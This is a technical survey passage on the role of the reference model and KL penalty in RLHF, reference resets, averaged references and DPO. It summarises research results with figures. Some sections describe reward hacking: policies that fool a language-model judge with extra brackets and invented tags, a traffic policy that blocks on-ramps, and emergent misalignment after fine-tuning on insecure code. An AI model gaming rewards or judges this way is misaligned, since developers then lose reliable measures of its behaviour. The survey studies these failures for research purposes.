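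GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the teacher with a 20-nat budget to the base model in 11.3% of comparisons, and the teacher with a 10-nat budget to the base model in 15.3%. Between the two teachers, it preferred the one with the 10-nat budget 82.3% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy had moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This guess about the training data is plausible, but they did not measure the share.

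The theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and Mixtral only roughly resembles it. The experiment used one model, one reward and seven training runs, and the team discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others. The harm was also mild. The theorem relies on reward-maximising policies having short descriptions, and the experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. Still, the results show that a moderate KL budget can allow simple behaviour that makes the policy worse.

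### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps all the hypotheses about the demonstrator that still have substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If either hypothesis gave B a probability of zero, the imitator would also give it zero.

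As long as the remaining hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An earlier proof shows that requests for help become rare over time.

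Nobody knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. They also accept that tying a system to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

### References that are too confident

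The ideal imitator leaves too many possibilities open in new situations, but neural networks fitted to a small set of demonstrations can leave too few. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots whose actions are sets of continuous numbers, such as the forces on their joints.

The reference in this setting is usually a network that predicts a mean action and a variance for each situation. The variance represents uncertainty, so it should be large in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Rudner and colleagues found that it was instead lowest in those situations, shrinking towards zero.

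This distorts the penalty. If the reference and the policy have mean actions μ_ref and μ, and the reference has variance σ_ref², the KL divergence includes the term

(μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ_ref²)

When the means differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 if the variance is 0.01 and 5 if it is 0.001. The penalty can therefore pull the policy strongly towards a poor action in a situation the demonstrations never covered. The training gradients grow in the same way and can make learning unstable.

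To confirm the cause, Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose mean actions reached 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. Smaller variances slowed learning or prevented it. Setting a minimum variance wasn't enough, because the penalty also needs to weaken as the policy moves away from the demonstrations.

They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they compared references that had the same mean actions and differed only in how they estimated variance. Policies trained with the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time. With the neural-network estimates, the success rate never rose above 20% and eventually declined.

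Training with the replacement is slower. With 15,000 data points from a simulated running robot, a round took 46.5 seconds instead of 12.0. These experiments involve physical control, and a Gaussian process would be hard to apply to text. But they show that a policy can stay close to a reference that is confident and wrong.

### Rare but enormous reward errors

Even a trustworthy reference doesn't guarantee that the penalty will limit the effect of errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into the true value of a response and an error. Their analysis depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

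Suppose one response in a million under the reference has an error of at least 1,000 points. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.08 nats. If errors of a million points occur once in 10¹² responses, the policy can gain the same 10 points by producing them once in 100,000 responses, with a KL divergence of just 0.00015 nats. Light-tailed errors don't allow such large gains at so small a divergence. If the probability of an error exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, gaining 10 points in this way would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either size of error.

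Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can reach any chosen average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference can barely improve it, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

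The problem extends beyond KL to quantilisers, which choose at random among responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of an ordinary response from the reference.

They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

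To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored thousands of sequences of random tokens and text from a chat model, and searched for inputs that would get unusually high rewards. The reward distributions mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The search also didn't find an input that would raise the average reward much while keeping the policy close to its reference. Producing the search's best input 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference.

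That is reassuring about these two models, although light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the error and the true value are probably not independent in practice. But the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A reward with an upper limit would rule out such policies.

### When a good proxy stops being one

Designers usually choose a reward that works well for behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore define reward hacking relative to the reference. In their definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference does.

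Their traffic simulation shows how the correlation can break down. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when cars behave like human drivers. But a policy that maximises average speed uses the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. People almost never drive like this, so the correlation under the reference didn't indicate the problem.

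Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the change from the reference, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference, and r is the correlation. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of π/π_ref − 1 under the policy, so it uses the probability ratio where KL uses the ratio's logarithm.

With a correlation under the reference (r) of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement. If r is 0.5 instead and χ² stays at 1, the limit is 0.27. Both the size of the safe region and a policy's distance from its edge therefore depend on the reference.

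The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare behaviour than the KL divergence. In the example where a policy raised one-in-a-million responses to 1%, the KL divergence was 0.08, but the χ² divergence would be about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in five environments, including RLHF. In the RLHF environment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. On the large model, the reference scored 16.37 and a policy trained with no penalty scored 9.16. Policies trained with the usual KL penalty scored 16.81, and those trained with a χ² penalty scored 16.94. Most of the benefit came from having a penalty, and the difference between the two penalties was small compared with the variation between KL runs.

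The penalty on individual actions was less useful in a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. It prevented a disaster but did not improve on the reference. Penalising the policy for reaching different situations from the reference, as well as for taking different actions, worked much better. Small changes don't build up this way in a single reply from a chatbot, but they could for an agent that takes many steps.

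These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. Developers who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength without it. The definition also compares a policy with its reference, so a policy that performs slightly better than a harmful reference doesn't count as reward hacking.

### A safety-tuned model as the reference

The evidence that staying close to the reference keeps a policy safe is stronger when the reference already behaves well and the aim is to stop further training from undoing this. Earlier work, including Qi and colleagues (2024), found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the user doesn't intend it.

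An extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may also suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This is a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data can look harmless.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as one such defense. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers and used the original model, which they presumed to be aligned, as a frozen reference. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain.

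| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned answers in the trained domain, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed about nine-tenths of the general misalignment in every case, and the answers were more coherent. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the effect is large and appears on all four datasets.

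The last two columns show that the penalty also made the model learn less from the data. Here that means fewer harmful answers, which many developers would welcome. Kaczér and colleagues consider the reduced learning a drawback because the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

They showed this more clearly with an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of the usual operators, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The reference gives high probability to answers based on the usual meanings, and the penalty kept the policy from moving away from them.

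The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. How much it would limit typical customers is still unknown.

Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data. They chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of such data reduced general misalignment by about 94% on average in the smaller model, and the model could still learn the swapped operators. This method also compares models, but it does so to select data, so it doesn't penalise every departure from the reference.

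The KL defence also depends on keeping the safe model as the reference, because a recent copy of the policy could already be misaligned. The protection does not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that even a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread beyond the training domain.

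## Should the reference in reinforcement learning be fixed, updated or removed?

A frozen reference suits developers who want to preserve how a model behaves, as Kaczér and colleagues did. Most developers use reinforcement learning to make the policy better than the model it started from, but a frozen reference penalises improvements as well as faults. Researchers have tried resetting the reference during training, averaging several models into one, and removing the reference.

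### Limits on each update and on total drift

Besides the reference, a training program usually keeps a second earlier version of the policy, called the old policy or π_old, which generated the current batch of responses. Generating text is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches π_old.

Two common algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), control this mismatch through the ratio π/π_old for each token. Once the ratio leaves a set range, moving it further out does not improve the policy's objective. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 0.8 to 1.4 and four gradient steps per batch. The high upper limit comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that also drops the KL penalty.

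This range limits the change in each update but not the total change over many updates. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.014 in one batch, and the next batch starts from 0.014. After ten such batches, its probability could be 0.01 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 0.29.

A fixed reference limits the policy's total divergence because the reference stays the same from batch to batch. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the total KL. Lambert describes how their program adjusted the penalty weight β by at most 2% at a time, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Most current recipes use a small constant β or no penalty.

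### How resets compound the reward

A reference reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Suppose training converges before each reset, so that every run ends at the optimum derived earlier. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1", the first two runs give

π₁(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(2r(x, y)/β)

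and after k runs

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k × r(x, y)/β)

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/k. If the reward or β changes between runs, the exponents still add together.

In the earlier 70/30 example, with β = 1 and a reference that gives B 10%, resets change the result as follows:

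| Runs completed | B's share | KL from the latest run's own reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.001 | 2.28 |

Each run stays within 0.09 nats of its own reference, but together the runs produce the same policy as a single run with β = 0.1. The original reference still determines the relative odds of responses with equal rewards, but it no longer limits the total drift. A developer who relies on the original reference for safety therefore has to keep measuring divergence from that model rather than from its latest replacement.

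### Resets in long training runs

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used resets in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, all with rewards a program could check. They kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), partly because it slowed the loss of entropy.

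As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy updates shrank. When Liu and colleagues simply extended the first run, scores on programming problems from the Codeforces site dropped sharply. They then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, which holds running averages of past gradients, and scores improved again. They did the same later when progress stalled, over eight runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

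The final model scored higher than the starting model by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

It is hard to say how much the resets contributed, because the team didn't run a controlled comparison with and without them. The team decided when to reset by watching the validation scores, and between runs they also added data, penalised responses that failed to end, and changed the number of samples and the length limit.

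The size of β also raises a question about the explanation. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the penalty in ProRL pushes a token's probability with a strength of

β × (π_ref/π − 1)

For a token that is more likely under the policy than under the reference, this push is never stronger than 0.0001. The push on a token equals that from a response one standard deviation above average only if the token is about 10,000 times more likely under the reference than under the policy, and the policy rarely samples such tokens. However, Liu and colleagues observed sudden spikes in the KL divergence, so a few extreme tokens could be responsible. Clearing the optimiser's state may also have helped.

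### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets helped only by weakening the penalty, lowering β should work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judgement, both to label the preference pairs for training a smaller reward model and to score the final policies. This let them check whether a policy had improved or had only exploited the smaller model's errors.

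They tuned β separately for each method and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Starting model | After SFT | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

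Resetting the reference helped a lot in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth. With Pythia 1B, no constant β did as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and using β/i in the i-th stage, which has the same optimum as resets at every stage. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

The optimum therefore can't explain the difference, which must come from the path training takes. In one comparison, a run with resets and a run with a fixed reference scored similarly on the smaller reward model after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets scored much higher on the gold model.

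Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. Just after a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradients are large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. In their measurements, the smaller reward model was also more accurate there. The next run starts from a region where the reward is more reliable, and the new reference helps keep the policy nearby. Their proof of the link between flatness and accuracy assumes continuous actions, so for text the link rests on these measurements.

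The advantage of resets didn't fully carry over to a second task, following general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty. The corresponding rates were 27.1% and 27.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 49.2% and 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, which leaves little time for resets to help.

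### Choosing which checkpoint to return to

Resetting the reference to the current policy also copies the policy's faults. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead anchor the policy to the best checkpoint so far. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on mathematics problems until its accuracy on a validation set, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), began to fall, even though the training reward was still rising. They then went back to the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and continued training from there, using it as the reference.

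An ordinary KL penalty towards this checkpoint didn't solve the problem. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, though later than it did without a penalty. With β = 1, accuracy remained stable but stopped improving. When the original base model was the reference, accuracy deteriorated quickly.

Huang and colleagues argue that the order of the models in the KL penalty lets the policy drop some of the reference's solutions with little penalty. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π || π_ref), but KL(π_ref || π), which does measure dropped solutions, fell much more slowly.

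ARMOR therefore removes the penalty and uses the reference to generate training data. The training group for each problem includes one correct solution generated by the reference. ARMOR also replaces π in the update ratio with the mixture α × π + (1 − α) × π_ref, and π_old with the corresponding mixture. This widens the permitted range for tokens that are likely under the reference. For example, with α = 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a token with probability 0.01 under the old policy and 0.5 under the reference can rise to about 0.037 in one batch, compared with 0.012 under the ordinary ratio.

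The average score on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% at the DAPO peak to 45.8%, and for Qwen3-8B from 45.6% to 54.3%. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the three sets, which inflates the result on that set, but scores on the other two also improved. The mixture raised the peak, but with the mixture alone, accuracy eventually fell. The reference's solutions prevented this collapse.

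Updating the reference helped here too. Resetting it to the current policy every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher peak performance than keeping the first checkpoint throughout. ARMOR also recovered from a checkpoint that had already deteriorated, though it didn't reach as high a level as it did from the best one. ARMOR needs extra sampling because the reference has to keep generating solutions until one is correct.

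### Averaged references

The reference can also be an average of several models' weights. This can work when the models start from the same pretrained network, because the average often performs at least as well as the individual models. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) trained two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds, then used one as the starting policy and the average of the two as the reference.

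They compared SALSA with ordinary PPO, using three models and three sets of prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. With ties counted as half a win, SALSA's win rates were between 50.7% and 57.2%. Most comparisons were ties. On the harder prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, for example, Llama2-7B with SALSA won 102 times, lost 62 times and tied 335 times. PPO was also a weak baseline, because it barely beat the SFT model in most of these tests.

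The choice of reference mattered more than these small margins suggest. The best β for SALSA was 0.01, while PPO needed 0.2 and produced gibberish at 0.01. Using only the second SFT model as the reference lowered the win rate against PPO to 43.1%. Using both SFT models as separate references and averaging their penalties also did slightly worse than PPO.

Even before reinforcement learning, the averaged model earned a higher reward than either SFT model. Because the policy starts from a different model than this reference, the penalty pulls it towards a better model from the first step. Chegini and colleagues compared SALSA with PPO and SFT but not with the averaged model, so their win rates don't show how much of the gain comes from this pull. They also found that a high β drove response length towards zero, since an empty response has no tokens on which the models can differ.

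In SALSA the average stays fixed. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use a moving average of the policy's own weights θ, which they update at every training step:

θ_average ← 0.99 × θ_average + 0.01 × θ_policy

If the policy moves at a steady rate, the average trails it by about 100 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually go. At the start of training, the average is close to the SFT model, so the policy stays close to it too. The policy can then move away from that model gradually, without sudden resets.

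WARP adds two steps: it merges several policies trained in parallel, then moves the result part of the way back towards the model they started from, which undoes some of the drift. Ramé and colleagues found that WARP gave Gemma 7B higher rewards than ordinary REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO) at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. This gain is for all three steps together. Each round of WARP also requires several training runs.

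More recently, Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, applied a moving average to reasoning and to agents that use a search engine. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. On HotpotQA, where answers require several facts, a 3-billion-parameter model with search improved from 29.7% to 45.8%. Both results also relied on a more precise estimate of the KL divergence, so the gains can't be attributed to the moving average alone.

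The usual RLHF objective penalizes each token for every later divergence in the response. Zhang and Ba instead penalize each token only for its own divergence, which they found works better for long chains of reasoning. They also worked out that a moving average becomes unstable if the learning rate or β is too high, because the policy overshoots its average by more each time.

### Training without a penalty

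Several methods in 2025, including DAPO, dropped the KL penalty for reasoning tasks. One reason is that a program can score these tasks by comparing the final answer with a known solution. Unlike a learned reward model, the program is equally reliable however far the policy has moved from the SFT model. Another reason is that models have to change a lot to learn to write long chains of reasoning, and a penalty on change can slow this learning. Without the penalty, the reference also no longer needs to run during training.

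*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty limits improvement because it keeps the policy within the reasoning that the reference already covers. But removing the penalty doesn't fully remove this limit, since the policy can still learn only from responses it samples.

That same dependence offers some protection. Lambert cites a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty on distance. They also found that this distance predicts how much of its earlier abilities a model forgets. DAPO has other safeguards, including the limit on each update and a filter that drops problems whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

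Liu and colleagues kept a small penalty because they started from a model that could already reason. They suggest the argument for dropping it applies mainly to base models, which have more to change. In their tests, both DAPO's wider update range and a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the loss of entropy, and they used the two together.

### What developers of open models do

Published recipes differ, though newer ones tend to leave out the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues report that training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used a small penalty (β = 0.001) and updated the reference along the way. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the penalty. Lambert writes that the developers of GLM-5, a 2026 model, removed it so that the model would improve faster.

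Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that kept a KL penalty, but Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. They may be describing different comparisons, since a term that keeps the policy close to the model that generated the current batch can look much like a KL penalty.

That second kind of comparison has become more important for agents that use tools. Their tasks can take dozens of turns, and the policy may be updated several times along the way, so different versions of it can produce different parts of one attempt. The software that generates text may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that training was stable below 5 turns but became less stable beyond 10. A small KL penalty towards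 a reference made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Other recent methods skip tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training policy and the generating policy.

A reference model can help monitor training even without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a training run of an Olmo 2 model with β set to zero, where the KL divergence from the reference was still recorded. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing. A sudden jump in the divergence would usually have indicated a bug or a broken model.

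### How much depends on a checkable reward?

Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. For one, a program checked the policy's answer, and for the other, a small language model was given the correct answer and scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' true accuracy.

| Reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
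|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program was the judge, the KL penalty gave no benefit and clearly held back the smaller model. When the language model was the judge, training without the penalty cut the larger policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies trained this way learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. Dropping the penalty therefore makes sense mainly when the reward is hard to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for these tests, so a better value might have narrowed the gap between training with and without the penalty when the program was the judge.

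Gradient regularisation, which did best in all four rows, uses no reference. It penalises large gradients directly, which steers training towards the flat regions that resets seem to find. The program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to adjust the update. This adds little time, because generating the responses takes far longer. The method could still fail if a wrong answer earned a high reward over a wide, flat region.

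Resets don't require a checkable reward, since the summarisation results used a learned one. But they compound any errors in the reward. If a response's reward is 0.1 too high and β is 0.3, the error multiplies the response's odds relative to an accurately scored one by 1.4 after one converged run and by 5.3 after five. The AlpacaFarm results also suggest that reward quality matters. Across three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets beat the ordinary penalty only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%.

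A checkable reward doesn't prevent every failure either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new problems fell while the policy kept getting more training problems right. Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder form of this failure on a harder set of mathematics problems. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. A program that checks only the final answer also doesn't measure tone, honesty or safety, so a developer who removes the penalty needs another way to detect changes in them.

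## How does the reference steer learning in DPO?

In standard DPO, the only reward is implicit and depends on the reference, so the reference affects how much the policy learns from each preference pair. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, still has a reward to train on if developers drop the KL penalty. The reference can distort DPO's learning if it ranks the two responses in the wrong order or has little in common with the model that wrote them.

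### From the RLHF optimum to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the optimum of KL-regularised RLHF, in which π*(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

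r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β × [log π*(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π*(y⁻|x) + log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and adjust it to make the labelers' recorded choices as likely as possible. Grouping the four terms by model gives two margins:

policy margin: m = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)

reference margin: m_ref = log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)

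The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (m − m_ref))

The reference model contributes one number per pair, which stays fixed during training. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that computing these numbers in advance halves peak memory use, because the reference no longer has to run alongside the policy.

In the earlier 70/30 example, the reference gave answer B a probability of 10%, so its margin for B over A, m_ref, is −2.20. If 70% of the labels favour B and β = 1, the average loss is lowest when m = −1.35, which is 0.85 above m_ref. That margin gives B a probability of 21%, the same as under RLHF.

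Most preference datasets contain only one preference label per pair, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy margin grows. How far the policy moves in practice depends on how large each pair's gradient remains during training.

### The reference as a weight

Each training step on a pair raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x). The strength of the push is β × w, where

w = σ(β × (m_ref − m))

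The reference affects only the weight w on each pair's gradient, not the gradient's direction. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, their margins are equal, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. The weight then falls as the policy margin rises.

The weight is useful. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without it could make the model degenerate. But m − m_ref measures only how far the policy has moved on a pair since training began, so a pair that started badly misranked gets the same weight as one that started correctly ranked if the policy has moved equally far on both.

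### Pessimistic pairs

A pair is pessimistic if the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability, which makes the reference margin negative. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* how such a pair can lose its influence too early. Suppose β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the policy margin to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one under the policy, but the pair's weight has already dropped to σ(−2), or 0.119. With a neutral reference, whose margin is 0, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.731.

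| Policy margin | Weight if the reference margin is −3 | Weight if the reference margin is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.269 |

By the time the policy assigns both responses the same probability, the pessimistic reference has cut the weight to less than a tenth of its neutral value. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

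To see how common pessimistic pairs are, they computed the margins of three references from the Llama-3-8B family on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. Stronger references were pessimistic on fewer pairs. But even a reference already trained on preferences with SimPO, which needs no reference itself, was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs.

Length probably explains part of this figure, since preferred responses tend to be longer and Yuan and colleagues did not adjust for length. Adding 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, lowers a response's log-probability by about 69. The margin can therefore be negative simply because the better answer is longer.

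Length differences can also make a pair lose weight early at the small values of β that developers use, because they can produce large margins. With β = 0.01, a weight of 0.119 requires margins a hundred times as large as in the example, such as −300 for the reference and −100 for the policy.

### Correct rewards and wrong rankings

The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly when the policy margin is above the reference margin, whereas the policy itself ranks it correctly only when its margin is above zero. In the example, the policy margin of −1 is above the reference margin of −3 but below zero, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and the policy does not.

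In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward accuracy from ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the policy is at least as likely to produce the preferred response as the rejected one. They consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because users receive samples from the policy, not from the ratio of two models.

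DPO ranks a pair correctly only if the pair's loss is at most −log σ(−β × m_ref), where m_ref is the reference model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If a pair has a reference margin of −3, its loss has to fall to 0.049 before the ranking flips. When the policy margin reaches −1, the loss has fallen to 0.127, but the ranking is still wrong. The average loss can therefore fall a long way without correcting many rankings.

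Chen and colleagues tested four publicly available preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. The models' ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm pairs was 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect optimisation would have given a median of 93% to 99% without the adjustment, depending on the model. These models probably learned from different preference data, so the team's own training runs are better evidence.

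Those runs trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and tracked 1,000 training pairs. When its validation loss was lowest, Pythia correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked incorrectly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening margins that were already positive. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

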